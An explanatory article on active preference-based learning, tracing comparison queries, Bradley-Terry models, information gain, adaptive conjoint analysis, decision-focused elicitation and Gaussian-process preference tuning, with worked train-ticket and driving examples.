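# Active preference-based learning: where it has been applied, and why learning reward functions is harder

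## Learning a preference by choosing the questions

Active preference-based learning is a method for finding out what a person wants. A computer program, the learner, shows the person two options, asks which one they prefer, and uses the answer to decide which two to show next. Market researchers and engineers have applied the method to consumer products, hearing aids and walking devices, and roboticists have used it to teach machines how to behave. "Preference-based" means that the data are choices between options, and "active" means that the learner picks the options. Each feature needs its own justification because it can be used without the other. A preference-based learner can ask for comparisons in random order, and many active learners never ask for comparisons.

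### Comparing instead of scoring

A *comparison query* shows a person two options and asks which they prefer. This seems to waste the person's effort, because a score between 0 and 100 can take about a hundred values and a choice between two options can take only two. Scores can also be converted into comparisons by putting them in order, but comparisons can't be converted back into scores. Processing data cannot add information to it (a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality), so it seems that scores must do at least as well as comparisons.

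Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that argument with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs. They gave each task to 100 people, randomly assigning each person either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. To make the two kinds of answer comparable, they turned the numbers into comparisons by ordering each person's answers to consecutive questions.

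| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Area of a circle | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of a piano key | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of an image to a search | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
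| Quality of an advertising tagline | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing did better on every row. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two things by scoring each and then checking which score is higher. If so, the inequality does not apply. The times are medians for a whole task, and the comparing version presented the questions in pairs, so part of the time saved may come from giving fewer answers. The last row and the row on image relevance are the closest to preferences, but neither task has a right answer. The "error" in those rows is the rate at which people's answers disagreed, which need not be error in a matter of taste. The gaps on those two rows are also small, at two and five percentage points.

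In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen specialists, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, to judge 150 paintings. The specialists scored the paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and also compared the same paintings in pairs. Their rankings agreed more when built from comparisons than from scores. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Comparisons still produced more agreement when the number of judgments was equalized. This is probably because experts use the rating scale differently, so one expert's 4 is another's 3, whereas "this one is better" means much the same from everybody.

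The comparisons also lost information, because they gave only an order in arbitrary units. To map it to the 1–5 scale, Zhao and colleagues needed paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, study how to pick the best few from a large pool, such as job applicants, and find a use for both kinds of question. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes little effort and shows roughly where a candidate stands. Comparisons separate the front-runners better, but early on they can easily be wasted on pairs of candidates who have no chance. Experiments in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) favour graded feedback more strongly, because language models trained with it did better on benchmarks of human preference.

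An answer to a comparison contains less information than a score, but it is often more reliable and quicker to get. Shah and colleagues showed that, under the standard statistical models, the error of both methods shrinks at the same rate as answers accumulate, so comparisons are more accurate when their noise is low enough. They advise trying both methods on a few items where the truth is known.

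### What the learner infers from the answers

Suppose the options are train tickets. A *feature* is a measured property of an option, here the price and the journey time. A *utility function* gives each ticket a number, which is higher for tickets the person likes more. The simplest kind multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Nobody can observe the weights directly, and the person may be unable to state them. The *hypothesis space* is the set of utility functions the learner considers possible, here every pair of weights. The *query space* is the set of questions the learner can ask. If each question asks the person to choose between two tickets, 100 tickets give 4,950 possible questions.

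People do not always pick the option with the higher utility, particularly when two options are close. The learner therefore needs an *answer model*, an assumed probability of each answer given the person's true preferences. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If option A has utility u(A) and option B has utility u(B), then

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}$$

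With utilities of 2 and 1, the chance of choosing the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Equal utilities give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Utilities of 102 and 101 give 73% again, because the formula depends only on the difference. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, draw the consequence that comparisons can identify differences in utility and nothing else, so no number of answers will fix a zero point. The size of the differences does mean something in this model: doubling every utility keeps the ranking and raises the 73% to 88%, which describes a person with the same tastes who answers more consistently. (Whether people's answers about robot behaviour fit this model at all became a matter of dispute from 2018.)

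The learner starts with a probability for every hypothesis and revises it after each answer by Bayes' rule:

$$P(w \mid \text{answer}) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid w)\, P(w)$$

Here w stands for the weights. The result is the *posterior*, the learner's probability distribution over the hypothesis space after the answers so far. Each answer raises the probability of the weights under which it was likely and lowers the probability of the others, but no single answer rules out any weights completely.

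A person's choice between two options can also change the estimates for other options. Goldberger and Rudi give an example with four items, in which a person prefers A to B and C to D, and then prefers B to C. The last answer raises the estimate for B and lowers the estimate for C. It also raises the estimate for A, because the person preferred A to B, and lowers the estimate for D, even though the question included neither A nor D. The effect is stronger when options share features. One choice between two tickets informs the estimated weight of price, which affects the estimate for every ticket.

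This spillover is why the choice of question matters. If one answer can provide information about thousands of pairs, the learner can skip most of the 4,950 as long as it asks about the right few. It chooses each question using a score called the *acquisition function*.

### What choosing can buy

The benefit of choosing the questions is easiest to see when only one number is unknown. Suppose a learner wants to find the highest surcharge a traveller would pay for a faster train, and knows only that this threshold is between 0 and 1 times the ordinary fare. In each question, the traveller chooses between the slow train at the ordinary fare and the fast train at the ordinary fare plus some surcharge. Suppose for now that the traveller never makes a mistake. If they choose the slow train, the threshold is below that surcharge, and if they choose the fast one, it is above.

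A learner that always asks about the midpoint halves the remaining interval each time, so ten questions leave an interval of length 1/1024, or about 0.001. If the learner picks n surcharges at random, the remaining interval has an average length of 2/(n + 2), which is about 0.17 for ten questions. This is because ten random surcharges and the true threshold make eleven random points, which cut the line into twelve gaps with an average length of 1/12. The answers narrow the threshold down only to the two gaps next to it, which have a combined average length of 2/12. Matching the ten midpoint questions would take about 2,046 random ones, most of them useless because their answers would already follow from earlier ones.

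Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, uses the same kind of example to show how much choosing the questions could help. To get the error below ε, a learner that asks random questions needs on the order of 1/ε answers, while one that searches by halving needs on the order of log(1/ε). He notes that the example is a special case because it has only one dimension and the answers are perfect. In a more realistic task, sorting newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey, active choice reached an accuracy of 0.810 after 30 labelled documents, compared with 0.730 for random choice. This advantage is far smaller than the factor of two hundred in the surcharge example.

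Active choice can also fail. Settles reports theoretical work showing that it has no advantage for linear classifiers in the worst case, and an experiment with logistic regression in which it sometimes needed more labels than random choice. The second result is a concern here because the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of features is a logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. He adds that publication bias may partly explain why most published results are favourable. The natural test is therefore to compare active choice with a *random baseline*, the same learner with its questions picked at random.

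### Measuring what a question is worth

Halving also fails when people make mistakes. If the traveller gives one wrong answer early, the learner discards the half of the line that contains the true preference and never returns to it. A learner that keeps a posterior instead of an interval can recover, but it then needs a way to value a question that shifts probability without ruling anything out.

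One widely used acquisition function is *information gain*, the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty from one answer. Uncertainty here means entropy, which for outcomes with probabilities p is

$$H = -\sum p \log_2 p$$

The unit is the bit. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of one bit, and a certainty has an entropy of zero. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write the information gain of a query Q with answer q in two equivalent forms:

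$$I(w; q \mid Q) = H(w \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_q\, H(w \mid q, Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\, H(q \mid w, Q)$$

The first form is the uncertainty about the weights before the question, minus the average uncertainty after it. For example, if two hypotheses about the weights are equally likely, the learner starts with one bit of uncertainty. Suppose the person chooses the first option with a probability of 90% under the first hypothesis and 10% under the second. If they choose the first option, Bayes' rule gives the first hypothesis a probability of 90%, which leaves an entropy of 0.47 bits. If they choose the second option, the second hypothesis gets 90% instead, and the entropy is the same. So the question provides on average 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information.

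The second form calculates the same number by taking the learner's uncertainty about what the person will choose and subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's preferences. Before the question, the learner gives each option a probability of 50%, so the entropy is one bit. Under either hypothesis, the person's answer has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the difference is again 0.53 bits.

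A two-way answer can carry at most one bit, because the first term is the entropy of a two-valued answer, which is at most log₂ 2 = 1, and the second term cannot be negative. The gain reaches one bit only when the learner considers both answers equally likely and the person is certain which to give. If both hypotheses predict the first option at 90%, the person can answer easily, but the learner gains nothing because it expects the same answer under either hypothesis. The learner also gains nothing if both predict 50%, because the person's answer is then random.

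The ceiling on information per answer sets a minimum number of questions for a task. Narrowing the surcharge from the whole line to a thousandth of it takes about ten bits, so the learner needs at least ten answers even if every answer is correct. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, each provides at most 0.53 bits, and the learner needs at least nineteen on average.

Offering more options increases the maximum information an answer can give, to log₂ 3 or about 1.6 bits for a choice among three, but the gain is limited in practice. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) cites advice from psychology to offer no more than about seven options at once, and finds that under any such fixed limit, extra options change the error only by a constant factor.

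*APReL* (2021), a software library for learning rewards from comparisons, offers information gain and four alternative criteria for choosing questions. One of these, volume removal, selects questions expected to rule out as much of the hypothesis space as possible, whatever the answer.

### Where the questions come from

In *pool-based selection*, the learner uses the acquisition function to score the candidate questions in a fixed set and asks the best one. In *query synthesis*, it constructs the next question by optimization. The midpoint search above was synthesis, because the learner could choose any surcharge. If it had been limited to ten real tickets, it could have narrowed the threshold only to the gap between two of their prices, however well it chose.

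Synthesis is more flexible, but a synthesized question may not make sense to a person. Settles describes a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which a neural network learned to read handwriting by generating images and asking people to label them. Many of the images were unrecognizable hybrids of several characters, which was a problem because a person had to read them. Settles also describes a robot that synthesized its own experiments on yeast and got its answers from the yeast's growth. It spent a hundredth as much on materials as random experiments would have required.

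Researchers on driving have both chosen questions from a pool and generated them by optimization. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) used a pool of 7,000 questions, built in advance from 19 plausible driving styles in 40 traffic situations, after discarding styles that, for instance, favoured a crash. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) raises the handwriting problem again for driving questions generated by optimization, which can be as informative as possible and still show a car moving as no driver would.

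### From tickets to trajectories

A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions. In a few seconds of driving, the states are the car's position and speed at each moment, and the actions are steering and acceleration. A *reward function* scores behaviour, and a machine then acts to maximize that score. Like the utility of a train ticket, the reward is usually a weighted sum of features, but here the features describe a trajectory. The 2018 driving study used seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and distance from the centre of the lane.

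A simple example uses just two of these features, speed and distance to the next car, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner shows a person two clips. In the first, the car overtakes closely (speed 0.9, distance 0.2). In the second, it hangs back (speed 0.5, distance 0.8). The learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses about the person. The "hurried" hypothesis has a weight of 3 on speed and 1 on distance, which scores the clips at 2.9 and 2.3. The "cautious" hypothesis reverses the weights and scores them at 1.5 and 2.9. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a hurried person picks the overtaking clip 65% of the time and a cautious person picks it 20% of the time. If the person picks the second clip, the probability of the cautious hypothesis rises from 50% to 69%. The question provides about 0.15 bits of information on average, well below the maximum of 1 bit. With a better pair of clips,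 the two hypotheses' predictions would differ more.

The arithmetic is the same as for tickets, but much else differs. There is no existing set of trajectories to choose from, so the learner or its designers must make them, and each must obey the physics of the car. The person has to watch two clips and judge each as a whole. Once the questions stop, the machine maximizes the reward function it has learned, including in traffic that none of the clips showed. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses comparisons because people often find it hard to demonstrate the motion they want or to say how much reward it should get. The paper presents the complexity and continuous nature of its queries as novel, and it also learns the reward function from a continuous hypothesis space. The question is what changes when people compare trajectories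 and the machine learns a reward function, and which of those changes make the learning harder.

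## Consumer surveys and decision aids, from the 1980s

Market researchers were already trying to save on comparison queries in the 1970s. A camera company planning a new model, for example, wants to know how much more customers would pay for better pictures or a changeable cover. *Conjoint analysis* is a family of methods for inferring this from people's reactions to whole products. The usual model is the weighted sum from the train tickets. Each feature has a *part-worth*, the amount it adds to a product's utility, so a product x has the utility

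$$U(x) = \sum_f u_f\, x_f$$

where x_f is 1 if the product has feature f and 0 if it doesn't, and u_f is the part-worth. (Part-worths do the same job as the weights in a reward function.)

An early method, Pairwise Trade-off Analysis, was designed to skip every comparison whose answer already followed from earlier ones. Researchers abandoned it in the late 1970s because they had no systematic way to find those comparisons. Its successor in the 1980s, Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, was a computer questionnaire that asked people how strongly they preferred one product to another. It favoured pairs that, by its current estimates, the person would find about equally attractive. Surveys that asked only for a choice became adaptive later. In the early 2000s, most still gave everyone the same questions or picked questions at random.

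### Cutting across the longest axis

*Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* (Toubia, Simester and colleagues, 2003) used a geometric method for questions about how much people prefer one product to another. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) extended it to simple choices between products. If a person picks one product over another and makes no mistake, the chosen product's utility must be at least as high as the other's. This inequality puts a flat boundary through the space of possible part-worths. The combinations of part-worths that satisfy every inequality so far form a polyhedron, or a polygon when there are only two part-worths.

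Suppose a railway wants to know what a traveller would pay to arrive an hour earlier, and what they would pay for a reserved seat. It assumes that the hour is worth between €0 and €40 and the seat between €0 and €10, so the possible values form a rectangle 40 long and 10 high. (Expressing both in euros keeps the example simple. The published method sets the scale differently.) The learner builds its question in three steps:

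1. It finds the centre of the region and its longest axis. Here the centre is an hour worth €20 and a seat worth €5, and the axis runs in the direction of the hour.
2. It finds the two points where that axis meets the boundary. One represents a traveller who would pay nothing for the hour, and the other a traveller who would pay €40.
3. It designs the product that each of these two travellers would like best, under a budget that makes both products equally good for a traveller at the centre. This gives a slow train and a train that is an hour faster and €20 more expensive.

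If the traveller picks the fast train, the hour is worth at least €20 to them, and the region shrinks to 20 by 10. The region is still longer along the hour's value, so the learner next offers the hour for €30. If the traveller refuses, the region shrinks to 10 by 10, and the learner can ask about the seat.

Cutting the rectangle across its longest axis puts each question where the uncertainty is greatest. Asking first whether the seat is worth €5 would also have halved the rectangle, but the remaining strip would have been 40 long and 5 high. That would have pinned down the seat's value quite well and added no information about the hour. Offering the hour for €38 would also be a poor question, because the likely answer removes only a twentieth of the region.

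Finding the longest line inside a polyhedron means listing all its corners, and with many attributes this takes too long while a respondent is waiting. Toubia and colleagues therefore approximate the polyhedron with an ellipsoid, whose axes are easy to compute. When each question offers four products, they base these on the ends of the two longest axes.

### How much the adaptive questions helped

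Toubia and colleagues tested the 2004 method on simulated respondents, whose true part-worths they knew. The products had four attributes with four levels each, and each respondent answered 16 questions with four products per question. They simulated 1,000 respondents in each of four conditions, which combined accurate or noisy answers with varied or similar tastes. If two products differed only in that one had the best level of an attribute and the other had the worst, an average respondent would pick the better one 73% of the time in the noisy conditions and more than 99% of the time in the accurate ones.

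The table compares the polyhedral questions with random questions, a fixed "orthogonal" design in which the attributes vary independently, and questions customized to the average respondent in a pretest. It shows the error in the estimated part-worths as a fraction of their average size. The estimates come from a hierarchical Bayes model, which uses everyone's answers to help estimate each person's part-worths.

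| Answers | Tastes | Random | Fixed | Customized | Polyhedral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Varied | 0.595 | 0.815 | 0.611 | 0.570 |
| Accurate | Similar | 0.446 | 0.692 | 0.769 | 0.418 |
| Noisy | Varied | 0.892 | 0.904 | 0.883 | 0.928 |
| Noisy | Similar | 1.027 | 0.964 | 1.018 | 1.033 |

Polyhedral questions did best when answers were accurate, but their error was only 4% and 6% lower than that of random questions. With accurate answers and varied tastes, they were no better than random questions at predicting which of four new products a person would like most (62.6% against 62.7%). With noisy answers, they had the largest error of the four methods.

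The advantage of polyhedral questions over random ones was much larger when the estimates for each person used only that person's answers. With accurate answers and varied tastes, the error was then 0.542 for polyhedral questions and 0.812 for random ones. Pooling data across people seems to make up for much of the information that random questions miss, so adaptive questions matter most when a learner has data from only one person.

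A business school used the method to redesign a 12-month programme for executives. It surveyed 354 potential students, who each answered 12 questions about programmes that differed in eight attributes, including format, tuition and the age of classmates. Of those who began the choice questions, 95% finished them, and the school went on to plan a more flexible format. The study shows that the method is practical with real people, but the school needed a single questionnaire, so there was no other method to compare it with. The size of the estimated part-worths, which determines how consistently people answer in this model, fell between the sizes used in the noisy and accurate simulations, so it is unclear whether adapting the questions helped.

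### Recovering from a wrong answer

The polyhedral method handles noise badly because, like the midpoint search, it treats every answer as certain. If the hour is worth €18 to the traveller but they mistakenly agree to pay €20 for it, the method rules out every value below €20, and its estimate can never reach €18. The method also can't detect the mistake, because each question divides the region that remains, so any answer leaves some part-worths that fit everything the traveller has said.

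*Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) replaced the assumption that answers are always correct with a model in which the respondent picks the best product with a fixed probability and otherwise picks one of the others at random. After each answer, the learner keeps both the old region and the part of it that fits the answer, and gives each a weight. If people choose correctly between two products 90% of the time and the question halves the region, the half that fits gets a weight of 80% and the whole old region gets 20%. The half that doesn't fit therefore keeps a probability of 10%, which later answers can raise.

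This takes a lot of computation, because each answer doubles the number of regions, to 65,536 after 16 questions. When there are too many, the software works through the ones with the largest weights for up to one second.

New simulations with eight questions per person tested each of the four conditions with four ways of estimating the part-worths. The version that allowed for errors did at least as well as the original in all 16 combinations and significantly better in nine. Adding a rough prior about the population helped further. With this prior, hierarchical Bayes estimates and varied tastes, the error was 0.448 for accurate answers, compared with 0.583 for random questions, and 0.584 for noisy answers, compared with 0.669. These gains over random questions are much larger than in 2004, but the prior approximated the distribution used to generate the simulated respondents, and the noisy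 condition was less noisy than before.

Toubia and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 2,255 wine consumers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, for companies that wanted to know whether Americans would accept screw caps on good wine. Each person answered two sets of choice questions, each designed by a different method, and later ranked six cases of wine that they might win in a lottery. The researchers could then check each method's predictions against a separate choice with something at stake, although the Australians' prize was hypothetical for legal reasons. They concluded that the new methods "show promise relative to existing methods".

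All of these methods choose one question at a time, which could be a mistake if a less informative question now would allow much better ones later. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, showed that under certain assumptions planning ahead does no better. If people choose wrongly between two options one time in ten, an answer provides at most 0.53 bits, so n answers provide at most 0.53n bits. A learner that can construct any options can always find a question that splits its posterior evenly and provides the full 0.53 bits, so it reaches this maximum without planning ahead.

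The result depends on people being equally likely to err on close and easy choices, whereas in the Bradley-Terry model they err more on close ones. It also depends on being able to freely construct the products to compare, since a fixed list may contain no pair that splits the posterior evenly.

### Questions that could change the decision

A market researcher wants to know the part-worths, but a person choosing a ticket or a medical treatment only needs a good option. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) point out that learning someone's full utility function is often infeasible because there are too many possible outcomes. They start from a prior over utility functions, which could come from a population of similar people. They then rate each question by its *value of information*, which is how much knowing the answer is expected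 to improve the decision.

Suppose the learner knows that an hour is worth between €20 and €30 to the traveller, with every value in between equally likely. If the fast train saves an hour and costs €15 more than the slow one, the traveller should take it, and no further question is worth asking. If it costs €24 more, the learner should still recommend it, because the hour is worth €25 on average, but there is a 40% chance that the recommendation is wrong. In those cases the hour is worth €22 on average, so the traveller loses an average of €2. Asking "would you pay €24?" prevents this loss, so the question is worth 0.4 × €2 = €0.80.

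| Question | Information gain | Value for this decision |
|---|---|---|
| Would you pay €24 for the hour? | 0.97 bits | €0.80 |
| Would you pay €25 for the hour? | 1 bit | €0.75 |
| Would you pay the middle price for a seat? | 1 bit | €0 |

The table assumes perfect answers and that neither train offers reserved seats. A learner that maximizes information gain would be as happy to ask about the seat as about the hour, even though the answer about the seat is useless here. (It would be useful if the traveller were going to take other trains later.)

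Chajewska and colleagues' method stops asking questions once the expected loss from its current recommendation falls below a threshold. In the example the expected loss is €0.80, so with a threshold of €1 the learner would recommend the fast train without asking anything.

Looking one question ahead can fail here, even though it was optimal for entropy. Suppose the hour is worth either €20 or €30 and a seat either €5 or €10, all independent and equally likely, and the traveller can buy both together for €27. The package is worth €32.50 on average, so the learner recommends it. Learning only that the hour is worth €20 lowers that average to €27.50, and learning only that the seat is worth €5 lowers it to €30. Both are still above the price, so neither question alone can change the recommendation, and each has a value of zero. Asking both questions can change it, because if both values are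 low, the package is worth only €25 and the traveller shouldn't buy it.

Boutilier's 2002 paper *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* presents a way to plan whole sequences of questions about a person's preferences. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of acting when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the person's utility function. At each step, the learner either asks another question, which takes some effort, or makes its recommendation. Boutilier argues that the learner usually doesn't need to know all of someone's preferences to make an optimal decision, and that it can ignore even relevant information if getting it isn't worth the effort.

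### Deciding without a prior

These calculations need a prior, and a bad prior can make a bad recommendation look safe. *Minimax regret* doesn't need a prior because it uses only the range of possible utilities. The regret of a recommendation is how much worse it is than the best option, and the learner picks the recommendation whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If the fast train costs €24 extra, recommending it could lose the traveller at most €4, if the hour is worth only €20. Recommending the slow train could lose them at most €6, if the hour is worth €30. The learner therefore recommends the fast train and can guarantee that the traveller loses no more than €4. But if nearly all travellers in this range value the hour at about €21, a learner with that prior would recommend the slow train. Minimax regret would still recommend the fast one, because the hour could be worth close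 to €30 to this traveller, even though that is very unlikely. To give its guarantee, minimax regret ignores what is known about other people, which seems worthwhile only when that knowledge is poor.

The learner can also choose questions to reduce regret. Asking whether the traveller would pay €24 reduces the largest possible regret to zero whatever the answer, while asking about €25 could leave a regret of €1. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) compared several procedures for reducing regret with as few questions as possible. It used *standard gambles*, in which a person chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, a person who prefers the certain outcome must give it a utility above p. The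 learner can set p to any value, just as it could choose any surcharge in the midpoint search.

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues applied the same criterion to products that customers configure themselves, where hard constraints determine which combinations are possible (*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, 2006). Roboticists later used regret to choose questions about rewards.

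### Recommendations that double as questions

Shopping sites usually recommend several products at once, and the customer's choice among them also answers a comparison query. The best products to show together need not be the ones with the highest individual scores. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to be hurried or thrifty. A hurried traveller gives the fast train a utility of 10 and the slow train 0, and a thrifty one does the reverse. Both give a medium train 7. The medium train is the best single recommendation, but the best pair is the fast and slow trains, because either traveller then has an option worth 10. A pair that includes the medium train gives 8.5 on average.

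It might seem that a site has to choose between showing good products and asking good questions. Viappiani and Boutilier showed in 2010 that, if people always choose their favourite, the best set to recommend is also a best question to ask. The argument has two parts:

- After each possible answer to a question, the site would recommend some product. If it instead shows all of those products together, the customer can do at least as well by choosing among them. So the best set is worth at least as much as the best question.
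- Once a customer has chosen from a set, the site can always recommend what they chose. So asking about a set is worth at least as much as showing it.

When people make mistakes, the match is no longer exact. Two excellent products of nearly equal utility may be worth showing together, but the customer's choice between them provides little information about their preferences.

### Two billion pairs and 95 questions

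Hospitals and governments use comparisons to build points systems, for example to decide which patients to treat first. One method is PAPRIKA ("Potentially All Pairwise RanKings of all possible Alternatives"), which is available in the commercial software 1000minds. Organizations have used it to prioritize patients and health technologies, write clinical guidelines and manage environmental resources.

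A system that rates patients on eight criteria, with four levels each, allows 4⁸ = 65,536 possible patients and about 2.15 billion pairs of them. In about 100 million of these pairs, one patient ranks at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one, so there is no need to ask which patient should rank higher. The remaining 2.05 billion pairs involve a trade-off.

PAPRIKA starts with pairs that differ on only two criteria. After each answer, it finds all the other pairs that the answer settles and removes them. For example, an employer might rank job candidates by education, experience and references, each either good or poor. Write a₂ and a₁ for the points for good and poor education, and use b and c in the same way for experience and references. If the employer cares more about good education than good experience, and more about good experience than good references, then

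$$a_2 + b_1 > a_1 + b_2 \quad\text{and}\quad b_2 + c_1 > b_1 + c_2$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the b terms gives a₂ + c₁ > a₁ + c₂, so the employer must also care more about good education than good references, and the software never has to ask which matters more. Pairwise Trade-off Analysis lacked this systematic search for implied answers in the 1970s. At the end, PAPRIKA uses linear programming to find points that fit all the answers.

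With eight criteria and four levels each, about 95 answers are enough to settle the pairs that differ on two criteria. In simulations, the ranking at that point was already very close to the ranking from settling every pair. People seem comfortable answering 50 to 100 such questions. The method saves questions by assuming that points add up and that the answers are right, so one mistaken answer can also wrongly settle pairs that the person never saw.

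### What kept these problems manageable

The executive education survey was a fairly large conjoint study. Its eight attributes had three or four levels each, which makes 11,664 possible programmes and about 770 trillion possible questions with four programmes in each. No computer could score all those questions between one answer and the next. But because utility is a sum of part-worths, only 18 of which are independent, the learner can identify the most uncertain ones and build a question about them.

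Even 18 part-worths are a lot to estimate from a short survey. A choice among four programmes provides at most two bits of information, so 12 answers provide at most 24 bits, or about 1.3 per part-worth. This is why pooling data from other respondents is useful.

The products were also easy to describe. Each programme was a column of eight short entries, so respondents could see everything the model used, though they may not have paid attention to every entry. They did not have to watch the programme or imagine how its attributes would interact over time.

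The learner could compose its questions almost freely. It could raise the tuition of an imaginary programme, leave the other seven attributes alone, and still describe a programme that a school might offer. When the ideal question required a level between two available ones, the nearest combination was usually close enough. A car's speed can't be changed independently like this, because driving faster also changes where the car is a second later and how close it gets to the next car.

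## Tuning images, hearing aids and walking devices, from 2005

Someone trying a hearing aid can usually tell which of two settings sounds better, but would struggle to score either one or to ask for three decibels more treble. Artists adjusting the look of a computer-generated surface have the same difficulty, as do people walking in a motorized leg exoskeleton. In each case, a few continuous parameters control the result, and the person sees, hears or feels it instead of reading a list of attributes.

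The part-worth models from consumer research fit these dials badly. A single weight for treble implies that more treble is always better or always worse, but a listener may want a sound that is neither muffled nor shrill. Giving each level its own part-worth allows a peak in the middle, but then an answer about +3 decibels (dB) provides no information about +2 dB.

### Assuming that similar settings feel similar

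Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the weighted sum with a looser assumption, that people value similar settings similarly. They expressed it with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any group of settings follow a joint normal distribution. Before any answers, the learner's guess for every setting is zero, with the same uncertainty everywhere. A formula called the *kernel* determines how closely the values of two settings are related. Chu and Ghahramani give this one as a simple example:

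$$K(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\kappa}{2} \sum_{i} (x_i - x'_i)^2\right)$$

Here x_i is the position of dial i, and κ controls how quickly the correlation between the values of two settings falls with distance. Suppose treble is the only dial, it runs from −12 to +6 dB, and κ is 1/36. The correlation is then 0.88 for settings 3 dB apart, 0.61 for settings 6 dB apart, and 0.01 for the two ends of the dial.

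The answer model assumes that a person's impression of each setting is its true value plus some normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The probability that they prefer setting a to setting b is then

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(a) - f(b)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where f is the person's preference function and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives an S-shaped curve much like the Bradley-Terry model's.

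Suppose a listener compares 0 dB with −6 dB and prefers 0 dB. If the initial uncertainty is 1 and σ is 0.5, Bayes' rule gives these estimates along the dial:

| Treble | −12 dB | −6 dB | −3 dB | 0 dB | +3 dB | +6 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess of value | −0.33 | −0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Uncertainty (standard deviation) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The estimate is highest at +3 dB, a setting the listener has never heard. It is close to the setting the listener preferred and far from the one they rejected, so the answer raises its estimate. The setting at −3 dB is equally close to both, so its estimate doesn't change. The uncertainty has barely fallen at any setting, as one would expect from a single answer.

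The exact calculation becomes too slow when there are many answers. Chu and Ghahramani therefore find the most probable values given all the answers and fit a normal distribution around them, which is called the Laplace approximation. They prove that finding those values is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck on values that are only locally the best. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct settings, but this matters little when a person answers a few dozen questions. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still uses this approximation and describes Gaussian processes as the standard model in many methods of this kind.

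The learner also needs a value for κ. If κ is too small, the learner assumes that preferences change slowly and can miss a narrow peak. If κ is too large, each answer provides information only about settings almost identical to the ones compared. Chu and Ghahramani choose the value that makes the observed answers most probable, which works when there are many answers. Researchers who later tried this with one person's few answers found it unreliable and set the value by judgment instead.

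### Looking for the peak

In *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh (2007) wanted to help artists choose how a material looks in computer graphics. Parameters with names like "Fresnel reflectance coefficient" control the look, and the effect of one depends on the others. Their program shows the artist two pictures of a material, and the artist picks the one closer to what they have in mind.

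They argued that the program should not try to learn the artist's whole preference function, because the artist only wants one material. Learning the whole function would require finding out exactly how bad the bad settings are, but the program can find the best setting while ignoring any that are clearly bad.

Finding the best setting can take far fewer comparisons than ranking them all. Suppose there are 2,197 unrelated settings and the person never makes a mistake. Finding the best one takes 2,196 comparisons, because every other setting has to lose at least once. Ranking them all takes about 21,000, because there are 2,197! possible orders and each answer can at best halve the number that remain. If similar settings are about equally good, both tasks take far fewer comparisons, but finding the best setting still requires learning less.

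Brochu and colleagues chose questions by *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a setting is expected to beat the best one so far, counting any shortfall as zero. For a setting x with a best guess μ(x) and an uncertainty s(x), it is

$$EI(x) = (\mu(x) - \mu_{max})\,\Phi(z) + s(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x) - \mu_{max}}{s(x)}$$

where μ_max is the highest guess among the settings tried so far and φ is the normal density. (The paper prints the two differences the other way round, which is the form for finding a minimum.) A setting scores well if its guess is high or if it is uncertain enough that it might turn out to be excellent.

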